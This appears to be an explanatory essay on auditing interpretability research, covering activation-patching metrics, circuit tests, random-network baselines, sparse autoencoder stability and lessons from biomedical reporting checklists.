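If a method finds the right circuit in 80% of benchmark models, and real models are similar, a reader who knows nothing else about a published circuit might give it an 80% chance of being right. An audit checks whether a particular study's circuit has more than a 20% chance of being wrong, perhaps because the researchers used unsuitable prompts or misread their results.

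The invented heart-attack study would have been wrong even if patching had an excellent record on every benchmark, because the study's metric did not measure the choice between urgent and non-urgent. A benchmark score measures how a method performs when someone applies it as the benchmark prescribes, so it can't show how one team used the method on another model.

A method's poor record doesn't refute a study that used it, either. If investigators with an activation oracle are right only 16% of the time, a claim that rests entirely on an oracle's answers deserves little trust. But if the researchers used the oracle only to get an idea and then tested that idea with an intervention, the quality of the intervention matters much more.

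Another option is to judge a study's explanation by the results of using it. The developers in the heart-attack example could adjust the components that the researchers identified and see whether the model's judgements change as intended. This would be more informative than any benchmark, although they would want to do it long before patients depended on the outcome. However, a success counts as evidence only if it would be unlikely under a false explanation, and the coset interventions did not meet that condition.

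### Whether the field is too young

SAEs are also the best example for people who think standards are premature. If researchers had agreed on guidelines for SAE papers in early 2024, they would probably have required authors to report reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. Google DeepMind's team later regretted relying on this measure, and a requirement might have kept the field working on it for longer. The tools also change quickly. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders did not exist then, so early-2024 guidelines would have included nothing specific to either.

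Lan and colleagues agree that a new field benefits from a period without rules, but think that interpretability now has enough experience to start writing them. They argue that early guidelines would be imperfect, but that drafting them would reveal where researchers disagree. If researchers wait, the field may grow too large and varied to organise. They also expect activation patching, steering and circuit discovery to last, much as good programming habits have outlasted particular software tools.

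This prediction is reasonable so far. Wang and colleagues used patching to study the name circuit in 2022, and Bai and colleagues still used the same circuit as a test case in 2026. Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5. SAEs are not on the list of lasting methods.

But a method can stay in use while the accepted way of testing it changes. To check a circuit, researchers often replace all activations outside it with average values and see whether the behaviour remains. The averages can come from sentences written for the task or from the whole range of text the model was trained on. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* reports that newer research on sparse circuits uses averages from the training text, which makes the test somewhat harder than the one used for the name circuit. A guideline from 2022 would still apply to circuit studies today, but its standard might be too low.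 This supports Lan and colleagues' preference for guidelines that people can revise at any time.

The same post says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests its author can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones to make progress. Nobody wants to switch to a harder test if their results would then look no more impressive than earlier ones. The post suggests that the field should value rigour more. Audits could help by recording how demanding each study's test was, instead of giving the same mark to every study that passed some test.

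The timing objection is persuasive against fixed thresholds and against detailed rules for methods that are only a year or two old. It is much weaker against requirements that don't depend on the method, such as releasing the code, because those would have been just as useful in 2024.

### Whether checklists become paperwork

Authors can tick a box on a checklist without doing anything differently. Journals in biology and medicine have used checklists for years, so those fields offer some evidence on how often this happens. The National Academies' *Checklists and Guidelines* (2020) contains the proceedings of a 2019 workshop where speakers reviewed that experience.

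One of the speakers, the neurologist Malcolm Macleod, began with the drug NXY-059, which protected the brain in animal studies but failed in a large clinical trial. Most of the animal studies did not report assigning animals to groups at random, or keeping the researchers unaware of which animals had received the drug (*blinding*). The few that did both found a significantly smaller benefit. Macleod and colleagues then examined more than 1,000 publications on animal research from five leading British institutions. Only 15% reported randomisation, fewer than 20% reported blinding, and 2% reported how the researchers calculated the number of animals they needed. When the rules for excluding animals were added as a fourth basic item, 68% of the publications reported none of the four and only one reported them all.

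The Nature journals introduced a checklist for life-science papers in 2013. Authors must submit it with the manuscript, and editors monitor compliance. The NPQIP study compared papers submitted before and after this change, and also compared them with similar papers in other journals, because reporting might have been improving everywhere. After the change, the Nature papers reported all four items substantially more often. Macleod still concluded that "a checklist, on its own, is not enough".

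Medicine has a longer history with CONSORT, a checklist for clinical trials. A 2012 systematic review found that 45% of trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT adequately reported *allocation concealment*, compared with 22% in other journals. Allocation concealment means that the person enrolling a patient can't know which treatment the patient will get. Journals that endorse a checklist may also attract better trials, which could explain some of the difference. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the trials didn't adequately report allocation concealment, although it was on the checklist.

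Checklists can improve reporting, but it is much less clear that they improve experiments. Researchers can satisfy a reporting item on randomisation by stating that they didn't randomise their animals. The later Nature papers could therefore describe the same kind of experiment more honestly. With such reporting, readers would have known to be cautious about most of the studies of NXY-059, but the studies themselves would have been no better. MIAME, the microarray standard, has the same limit because it also covers only reporting.

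The closest thing to evidence about practice is a survey of authors who had published in Nature journals, in which 78% said they continued to use the checklist to some extent in their own work, whatever journal they had in mind. The survey also found that 83% thought the checklist had significantly improved the reporting of statistics, but that figure is about reporting rather than practice. Both figures are opinions, and only from people whose papers the journals had accepted.

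Opinions can be a poor guide to whether a checklist works. A group of editors and other experts designed a checklist called MDAR as a minimum standard for the life sciences and tried it at 13 journals. Of the 211 authors who answered the survey, 80% found the checklist very or somewhat helpful. But when two people independently assessed 89 of the manuscripts, they agreed on some items hardly more often than expected by chance. They disagreed about whether an item was relevant and whether the authors had met it. Lin and Liu's coders had similar trouble deciding whether a paper partly discloses its assumptions.

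Lack of time may be one reason assessors disagreed. Editors spent an average of 24 minutes on each manuscript, and the checklist had 42 items, or about 34 seconds per item. Only 15 of the items were relevant to more than half of the manuscripts. Macleod suggested that assessors might agree more if they spent longer on each item, and that journals could show authors only the items that apply to them.

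In the National Academies proceedings, Sowmya Swaminathan, who was responsible for editorial policy at Nature's publisher, said that checklists have to be mandatory and that someone has to monitor compliance, which is expensive. Auditors who work after publication could do the monitoring, but unlike an editor they can't hold back a paper until its authors comply. Shai Silberberg of the US National Institutes of Health attributed poor compliance partly to the length of the lists. The 2010 version of CONSORT had 38 items, and important ones are easy to overlook among so many. Silberberg would begin with the few items that matter most and add others once researchers have adopted those. Biologists could start with randomisation and blinding because they had evidence, including the studies of NXY-059, that experiments without them tend to produce exaggerated results.

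## Which criteria the evidence supports

Interpretability researchers have less direct evidence for their criteria than biologists had for randomisation and blinding. To test a criterion, researchers take a method, change one choice or apply it where there is nothing to find, and see whether the conclusion changes. Such experiments can show that a choice matters, but not how many published findings are wrong because of it. They also rarely provide the pass mark an auditor would need before failing a study.

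### Metrics and corrupted prompts

Much of the standard advice on patching comes from Zhang and Nanda's *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which repeated earlier experiments with different settings. One setting it varied was how to corrupt a prompt. *Token replacement* swaps a key phrase for a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". *Gaussian noising* keeps the phrase but adds random noise to the numbers that encode it.

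Meng and colleagues used noise to study how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, and traced the recall to MLP layers in the early-middle part of the model. (Unlike an attention head, an MLP layer processes each position in the text separately.) Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16 when they used noise, but it almost disappeared when they replaced tokens instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement, depending on how many layers they patched at once.

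Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways that have nothing to do with the missing fact. Their evidence comes from the name circuit in GPT-2 small. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the name give it 0.58 of their attention. Token replacement leaves this pattern intact and only switches the roles of the two names. With noise, the heads give 0.26 of their attention to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that determine where the copying heads attend. This recovered the whole logit difference after token replacement, but only about half of it after noise.

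Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that noise always exaggerates. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

Zhang and Nanda found another reason to prefer the logit difference to probability. Probability can't fall below zero, so it can hide heads that work against the right answer. After token replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average, which for a harmful head meant below −0.027. One of the two known harmful heads had an effect of −0.022, so they missed it when they used probability, but they detected both when they used the logit difference.

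The threshold of two standard deviations replaced judging plots by eye, but it would make a poor pass mark. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If their effects were normally distributed, about seven would cross the threshold even if none had anything to do with the task.

The choice of word to corrupt also matters. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three main copying heads when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three under almost every combination of settings when they corrupted the other two names in the sentence. Both choices are valid because they trace different information through the model. An auditor can therefore check whether a result holds under a second corruption, or whether the paper limits its claim to the one it used, but can't require a particular corruption as the correct one.

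Patching several layers at once raises a similar problem. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the effects of patching each layer alone. This is evidence that the layers work together, so it doesn't justify singling out one layer.

### Directions that work only when someone patches them

A concept may correspond to a direction in a component's activations (a particular combination of their values) rather than to the whole component. Researchers can patch one direction and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a patch can produce the expected change through a route the model does not normally use.

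The simplest example is a network that outputs the number it receives. For an input x, its three hidden values are (x, 0, x), and its output is the third value plus twice the second. Only the third value carries the input to the output. The first is not connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5. Patching the third value changes the output to 5, as it should. But patching along the direction halfway between the first two values also changes the output to 5, because the hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch uses the difference in the first value between the two runs to change the second value, which affects the output. Without the patch, the first value has no effect on the second.

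The same thing can happen in real MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, each one expands the activation at a position to 3,072 numbers and then compresses the result to 768, so at least three-quarters of the directions in the larger space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used an automatic search to find a direction that carries the order of the two names in the sentence. They searched the residual stream, which is the model's running total, and one MLP layer to which Wang and colleagues had attributed no significant role in the task.

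The table shows how much of the logit difference each patch removed. Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole component | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches have similar effects. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself, and patching the entire layer slightly strengthens the right answer.

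Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method, disagreed with this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They accept that such directions are common but see them as facts about the network's geometry, not illusions. They also argue that removing the disconnected part would lead us to reject good directions. Their example is the third hidden value in the small network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this raises the output from 1 to only 1.8.

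This counterexample depends on the length of the patch direction. Makelov and colleagues define a patch by a direction of length one, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than that. Rescaled, it becomes about (0, 0.894, 0.447). The two runs differ by 4 × 0.447 ≈ 1.79 along this direction, and each unit adds 2 × 0.894 + 0.447 ≈ 2.24 to the output, so the output rises by 4, to the correct value of 5. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling would make the apparent loss worse, but it actually removes the loss. However, the misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, because a network with a single output number has only one connected direction. This network therefore can't show whether the check works.

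Wu, Geiger and colleagues make a better point about the metric. The MLP patch removed 46.7% of the logit difference but changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They regard this as a failure to find anything. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 and the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a task, so three with this effect could together change the answer. Which measure is appropriate depends on whether the paper claims that a component contributes to the behaviour or controls it, and authors can easily report both.

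The reply also criticises Makelov and colleagues' experiment on factual recall because they fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to their experiment on names, where they tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

The most useful evidence for an auditor doesn't depend on the disputed check. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. If a search succeeds in a random layer, its success in the trained layer is weak evidence that training put the concept there. Researchers who search for a direction should therefore run the same search with random weights and report what happens when they patch the whole component. Nobody has established how much of the effect has to survive that patch.

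### Why removing one component at a time is not enough

Papers about circuits usually claim that the circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, that its parts are necessary, or that it is minimal, meaning that it has no parts to spare. Lan and colleagues write minimality as a condition on every component k of a circuit C:

D(M, C without k) > D(M, C).

Here D is the distance between the circuit's behaviour and that of the full model M, so every removal must make the match worse. Removing each component in turn, the obvious test of necessity or minimality, can give the wrong result with as few as two components.

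Two hypothetical models each do a task with components A and B. The logit difference is 3 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails.

| Components that work | Model 1: either is enough | Model 2: both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 3 | 0 |
| Only B | 3 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If a researcher deletes one component at a time from model 1, the logit difference stays at 3, so both components look irrelevant even though the model fails when both are deleted. In model 2, deleting either component reduces the logit difference to 0, so the same test detects both.

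Patching clean activations into a corrupted run starts at the bottom of the table and gives the opposite result from deletion. In model 1, restoring either component brings back the full 3. In model 2, restoring one component has no effect because the other is still missing. Deletion can therefore miss components that substitute for each other, and restoration can miss components that only work together, so a study that uses only one of these tests may overlook the whole mechanism.

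The minimality condition also gives the wrong result for model 1, rejecting the complete mechanism and accepting either half of it. The circuit containing both A and B fails because either one can be removed. The circuit containing only A passes because it matches the full model and stops working without A, and the circuit containing only B passes for the same reason.

Testing pairs would expose the problem. Take the result with both components, subtract the result with each one alone, and add the result with neither. Model 1 gives

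3 − 3 − 3 + 0 = −3,

and the negative sign means that the components can replace each other. Model 2 gives 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +3, which means that they depend on each other. Two components that simply add their effects would give 0.

The name circuit has 26 heads and therefore 325 pairs, few enough to test. But removing only two components at a time would not reveal a set of three interchangeable ones, and testing every subset of the 26 heads would take about 67 million runs, which is too many to reasonably demand. An auditor can more practically ask researchers to remove groups of components that seem to do the same job, which is how Wang and colleagues found the backup heads.

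### Statistical tests for circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the usual claims about circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six known circuits. Two were in models compiled from human-written programs. The other four were in trained models: the name circuit, a circuit that completes a range of years with a later year, an induction circuit that continues a repeated pattern, and a circuit that predicts variable names in Python documentation.

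The team designed three strict tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts. A circuit fails if there is good evidence that its share of wins is outside the range from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's scores.
- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant connection matters, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed connections from those. A real connection should have a larger effect than 90% of them.

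| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Years | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures on minimality were substantial. The team could remove about 20% of the connections in the name circuit and about half of those in the year circuit without making either much less faithful.

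However, the name and year circuits matched the full model significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections, and the induction and Python circuits beat random circuits with 30%. So the name circuit fails as an exact account of the task but easily passes as a better-than-random one. An audit should record which of these two claims the paper made.

Authors could make a circuit more likely to pass the strict tests for equivalence and independence by using few prompts, because a circuit passes if the test finds no clear difference, and a small experiment finds fewer differences. Suppose a circuit does better than the full model on 5 of 20 prompts. If its true share of wins were 40%, the edge of the permitted range, a result this low would occur about 13% of the time, so the circuit passes at the usual 5% level. A circuit with 50 wins in 200 prompts has the same share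 of wins but would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often these tests miss a real difference. An auditor should not accept a pass unless the study used enough prompts to detect a real difference.

The equivalence test also counts wins regardless of their size. A circuit that is slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that is much better on half the prompts and much worse on the other half passes. Authors should also report the average gap.

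Another result from Shi and colleagues supports Zhang and Nanda's warning about corruption. For names and years, they found that knocking out the entire model did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone. This happened when they replaced activations with ones from a corrupted prompt, but not when they set activations to zero. A large drop in performance after removing a circuit is therefore weak evidence that the circuit is necessary, unless another removal method also produces the drop.

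These tests are easier to audit than most because they have explicit cut-offs, though one team chose the 40% to 60% range and the 90% rule. There is some reason to trust the tests, because the compiled circuits, which are known to be correct, passed all three. But two examples are weak evidence of how often the tests would reject a useful circuit in an ordinary model.

### Null baselines

The case for null baselines began with *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of an image according to how much they influenced a model's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues reasoned that an explanation of a trained model should change if the model's weights change. In a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for instance, the weights are the output's sensitivities to each input, so new weights require a new explanation. The researchers randomised the weights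 of image models, both cumulatively across layers and one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of these methods, reports that two popular kinds of map, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the weights or the training data. The training data result came from a separate test, which compared models trained on correct labels with models trained on shuffled ones. The team that ran the tests used three measures of similarity between maps, so whether a method passes also depends on the measure and on how much similarity is too much.

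*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputed the result by showing that it depends on the images. If an image contains a single object on an empty background, a good map and an uninformative one might both highlight the object. The new experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained models and produced a visibly different map for a random one, so it passed the check. A null baseline is informative only if a good method could produce a different result on it than on the trained model.

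Heap and colleagues later applied the same kind of test to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They trained SAEs on the activations of transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, and still obtained features that looked interpretable. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Its later title, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), shifts the focus from the autoencoders to the scores researchers use to rate them.

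The result has two possible interpretations. The harsher one is that SAEs produce tidy features from almost anything, so tidy features reveal little about a trained model. The other is that the autoencoder works but the score measures the wrong thing. A random transformer still gives different words different activations. If an SAE finds a feature that responds only to the word "dog", describing it as a dog feature is correct, even though the feature comes from the text and not from anything the model learned.

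An auditor doesn't need to decide between these explanations, because under either one, an interpretability score that a random network can match is no evidence of what a model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is devoted to testing SAEs against random baselines, so the comparison is no longer unusual, and there is little excuse for leaving it out of a new SAE paper.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the argument to the whole field. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. With 100 independent tests at the 5% level, about five will appear significant even when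 there is no real effect.

The paper tests a version of BERT, an early language model, with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this from the activations better than chance. Each correlation is weak, and a standard correction for multiple tests should remove them. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because random activations still contain information about the words, and words such as "awful" help predict whether a review is positive. The probe's accuracy is therefore real, but it doesn't show that the model has learned anything about sentiment.

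The right baseline for such a probe is therefore its accuracy on a random network rather than chance. Suppose a probe reaches 85% on a trained model and 80% on random copies of it, where chance is 50%. Training then accounts for at most 5 of the 35 percentage points above chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports tests in which comparing probes with randomised networks eliminated some false findings and made many of the remaining effects much smaller.

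This comparison comes closest to having a defensible pass mark. If a researcher analyses m random networks, and r of them score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is

(r + 1) / (m + 1).

With 19 random networks for comparison, the trained network must beat them all to reach the 5% significance level. That level is a convention, but it is familiar and has a clear meaning. A study should also report the size of the advantage, because the trained network could beat all 19 by a trivial amount.

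The right baseline depends on the question. The control that exposed the weakness in the coset study, for example, used fully trained networks rather than random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising one part of the network or using a partly trained copy, but treats passing such tests as a low bar. They can show that a result would have appeared anyway, but they can't distinguish between two explanations that both beat the baseline.

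### Stability across seeds, sizes and prompts

Someone who trains an SAE twice on the same data may get two different dictionaries (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). This matters little to a researcher who only wants a useful feature for steering a model, but it is a serious problem for one who claims to have found the model's own basic units, because those should not depend on how the SAE was initialized.

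Dictionary size also affects which features an SAE learns. Leask and colleagues found that about a third of a larger SAE's features were missing from a smaller one. According to Lin and Liu, the team also trained another SAE on the features, and it broke down features of the larger dictionary into combinations of features from the smaller one.

A larger dictionary ought to contain more, so the missing third is not necessarily a fault. Most of the larger dictionary did overlap with the smaller one, so Lin and Liu go too far when they suggest that, without a single correct dictionary, the choice is as arbitrary as a rotation. The second experiment is more damaging, because a feature that splits into simpler ones is hard to call a basic unit.

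An auditor can ask authors to train several SAEs with different seeds and sizes and report how many of the important features reappear. That count depends on how similar two features must be to count as the same, and there is no agreed threshold. Checking whether the features behind the paper's main claim reappear is more informative than averaging over thousands that the paper never mentions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which circuits often failed to generalise to new data and changed with minor experimental choices. Shi and colleagues also warn that their verdicts apply to the original experimental settings, and that circuits are not robust when those settings change.

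Retesting a finding with a different method can confirm only part of it. Wang and colleagues identified two heads in one layer of GPT-2 small that help to track the order of the names. In their reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues used a different method to search for the same information, and those two heads again mattered most. But patching only these two produced the expected answer less than 20% of the time, compared with about 48% for patching the combined output of all the attention heads in the layer. The second study supports the claim that these heads are important, but not the claim that they act alone.

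Instability on new prompts is harder to interpret, because the model itself may solve different versions of a task in different ways. A circuit that works only for sentences of one form could correctly describe how the model handles that form. If a paper presents the circuit as an explanation of how the model identifies the right name in general, an auditor should fail that claim and keep the narrower one. The instability is no reason to fail a claim restricted to the tested sentences.

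### When several explanations fit

Even a stable result that beats a null baseline may have rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues found many perfect explanations of one small network, and similar searches have found incompatible explanations of random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes. Sometimes the data don't determine which of several explanations is correct, as when many dictionaries reconstruct the same activations, and restricting the kinds of explanation that count can help. In other cases the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, like components A and B above, and researchers need more targeted interventions to separate them.

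Causal abstraction can also fit too much because researchers must choose what kind of match to allow between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations. Sutter and colleagues (2025) found that the method can produce explanations even for random networks, and Lan and colleagues cite this result as a warning that causal abstraction may become too permissive to be informative.

In a constructed example, a network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Its first layer only stores the two bits, and a later layer computes the answer, v. Someone claims that the first layer already contains v.

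To support the claim, they rewrite the stored pair (x₁, x₂) as (v, x₂). This loses no information, because x₁ can be recovered from v and x₂. They then take the input (1, 0), for which v is 1, and replace v with 0 from another input. The stored pair translates back to (0, 0), and the network outputs 0, as the claim predicts. The same replacement works for every pair of inputs, so the test gives a perfect score even though the first layer has computed nothing, because the translation itself computes v.

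Allowing only linear translations would block this trick, since no weighted sum of x₁ and x₂ gives v for all four inputs. But the restriction would also miss any non-linear encoding a real network might use, and nobody has found a rule that avoids both errors.

A trivial algorithm can also get a perfect score. Wu, Geiger and colleagues criticized the factual-recall experiment because the fitted direction only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer. An algorithm that only returns that answer would match any network that can be made to do so, but it would explain nothing about how the network recalls facts.

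No experiment can prove that an explanation has no rivals, so uniqueness can't be a condition for publishing. An auditor can still ask authors who claim to have found *the* mechanism to state in advance which translations they allow, run the same search on a random network, and test at least one serious alternative.

### The criteria side by side

The thresholds in the last column come from individual studies or general statistical practice. Interpretability researchers have not adopted any of them as a common standard.

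| Criterion | Claims it applies to | Check | Is a threshold agreed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable metric | A component favours one answer over another | Recompute with the logit difference, and count how many answers change | No |
| Realistic corruption | Patching locates a behaviour | Use prompts the model could normally meet, and try a second corruption | No |
| Normal pathway | A direction found by search carries a concept | Patch the whole component, and repeat the search with random weights | No, and researchers dispute the check that removes the disconnected part |
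| Sufficiency | A circuit reproduces a behaviour | Compare it with the full model and with random circuits | No; Shi and colleagues allow a 40–60% share of wins |
| Necessity | The behaviour depends on certain components | Remove them singly and in groups, in more than one way | No |
| Minimality | A circuit has no parts to spare | Compare each connection with irrelevant ones | No; Shi and colleagues use a 90% rule |
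| Null baseline | A result reflects what the model learned | Repeat the analysis on random networks, or where the explanation must be false | Partly: the real result should beat the baseline, usually at the 5% level |
| Stability | A finding holds beyond one run or one type of prompt | Repeat with new seeds, dictionary sizes or prompts, as the claim requires | No |
| Uniqueness | The authors have found the only or true mechanism | Fix the permitted explanations in advance, and test a rival | No |

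## What an auditor from outside the field needs in writing

A regulator, a hospital or a peer reviewer from another field may have to judge an interpretability study without having run a patching experiment. Lan and colleagues expect such readers to use written guidelines as a reference. A criterion like "suitable metric" may be enough for specialists, who know from experience what counts as suitable, but an outsider needs that written down.

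### What specialists know without being told

Researchers have written some of this knowledge down. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) collected advice from their own work with the method, much of it about what a result does not mean.

One example compares the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden. It can't find components that detect a political leader or indicate that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both prompts. A specialist therefore knows that the results leave out these components and don't cover everything the model does to complete the sentence.

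Specialists also know that backup heads, like those in the name circuit, can make an important head look minor. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, disabling a head that normally adds 2.0 to the logit difference might lower the difference by only 0.6, and an outsider could easily conclude that the head hardly matters.

The choice of experiment also depends on the stage of the research. To look for a circuit, researchers usually patch one component at a time and use pairs of prompts that differ in a single respect. To confirm a circuit, they use more varied prompts, corrupt everything outside the circuit at once and check that the behaviour survives. If a paper reports only the first kind of experiment, its candidates for a circuit are still unconfirmed.

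### Passing a bad paper and failing a good one

If a paper looks professional, outsiders can easily miss that it lacks a vital control. *Scientific American* and Axios covered a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. According to AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, the result was bogus because of *data leakage*, meaning the researchers had tested their model on data identical or very similar to its training data.

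Heimersheim and Nanda's made-up circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows how this could happen with patching. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to produce "Prize". The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring only the neuron's activation brings back the right answer, because the stored activation already includes the head's contribution. The answer doesn't return if researchers restore only the head, because "Peace" is still missing.

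A paper could report these results accurately, release its code and still conclude that the neuron does the task alone. An outsider could reproduce every number and approve the paper. A specialist would ask for the opposite experiment, in which researchers patch corrupted activations into the clean run. Patching either the head or the neuron this way breaks the answer, so both are necessary.

If the paper includes both experiments and claims only that its circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, it doesn't need to show that the circuit is minimal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that researchers typically don't claim to have found the smallest circuit. An outsider with a long list of criteria might still fail the paper for leaving out that test.

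Auditors of clinical trials face the same problem. In *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* (da Costa, Beckett and colleagues, 2017), experienced raters judged 91% of a set of physical therapy trials to be at high risk of bias because the therapists knew which treatment they were giving. This is difficult or impossible to hide in most physical therapy. Da Costa and colleagues also explain that the lack of blinding need not cause a high risk of bias in a trial that compares two ways of manipulating the spine if, for example, experts in each technique treat the patients assigned to it.

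Language models may have learned the published tutorials well, but Lan and colleagues note that much of the field's knowledge is scattered across chat servers and forum threads that may not be in the training data. Models can also apply a rule too literally, as MechEvalAgent did when it failed studies for repeated code that the human judges didn't mind. A model trained on advice to use the logit difference might fail every paper that uses another metric.

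*Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of competing objectives in the language model Llama-2, uses the *log-odds* of an answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the answer's probability. When a model is almost certain of an answer, the log-odds can change a lot while the probability and its logarithm barely change. For example, if p rises from 99% to 99.9999%, the probability rises by less than one percentage point and its logarithm by only 0.01. The log-odds rise by 9.22, as does the answer's logit if all the other logits stay the same.

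Log-odds compare one answer with all the others combined. In the earlier example of a model that labels patients, a patch doubled the probability of "urgent" from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.30 to 0.60. The log-odds of "urgent" rise from −2.20 to −1.39, even though the patch has not changed the choice between the two labels. Log-odds would suit a claim about how strongly the model favours "urgent" over everything else, but not one about how it chooses between the labels. A list of approved metrics can't capture this difference, so a guideline has to begin with the claim being tested.

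### Rewriting "check that the metric is appropriate"

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem. It is a checklist for studies that base scientific conclusions on how well a machine-learning model performs, and its 32 items are grouped into eight modules, from the study's goals to its limitations. When the 19 authors discussed a draft, one of their main conclusions was that each item needed its own guidance.

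In one item, for example, authors state which population or distribution the claim is about, and in a later one they explain why the data represent it. The guidance for each item describes what to report and cites relevant literature. Kapoor and colleagues deliberately took no side in unresolved disputes about methods and intended the checklist to supplement each field's own norms. They also removed items that would apply to only a few studies.

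An auditor of patching studies also needs the more specific items, along with rules for reaching a verdict. A usable version of "check that the metric is appropriate" could read as follows.

| Part of the guideline | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The metric measures the choice that the claim is about. |
| Claims it applies to | Claims, based on activation patching, that a component makes the model favour one answer over another. Judge each claim separately. |
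| Where to look | Find the claim in the abstract and conclusion. Find the metric's formula in the methods section, appendix or code, and check the captions of the main plots to see what they show. Use the prompts and code to find out which answers the model could give. |
| Evidence required | The paper names the two answers, uses a metric that compares them, and reports the result for every component in the claim. The logit difference qualifies, as do scaled versions of it and the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. |
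| When to call a specialist | The metric is not one of those above, two metrics support different conclusions, or the model has only two possible answers and the paper reports only average probabilities. |

The auditor then chooses one of five verdicts and records the passage or line of code that supports it.

| Verdict | When to give it |
|---|---|
| Pass | The paper has the required evidence, and it supports the claim. A paper also passes if the model has only two possible answers and the probability of one of them, reported for each prompt, supports the claim. |
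| Partial | The evidence supports the claim for some components but is missing for others. |
| Fail | The comparison between the two answers contradicts the claim, or every result behind the claim scores one answer alone although the model could give more than two. |
| Not applicable | The paper doesn't use patching to support a claim about a choice between answers. |
| Cannot tell | The paper, the code and the authors' replies don't reveal how the metric works or which answers were possible. |

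The experiment on names by Makelov and colleagues passes this criterion. Their patches are meant to make the model output the repeated name in a sentence instead of the correct one, and they measure how much each patch reduces the logit difference between the two names. To explain the scale, they note that the difference averages about 3.5 without a patch, which makes the correct name about e^3.5 ≈ 33 times as likely as the repeated one. Passing doesn't settle whether the model normally uses the direction they patched.

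Lan and colleagues' invented heart-attack study claims that certain components detect urgent cases, but it reports only the probability of "urgent". The study fails if the model could give answers other than the two labels.

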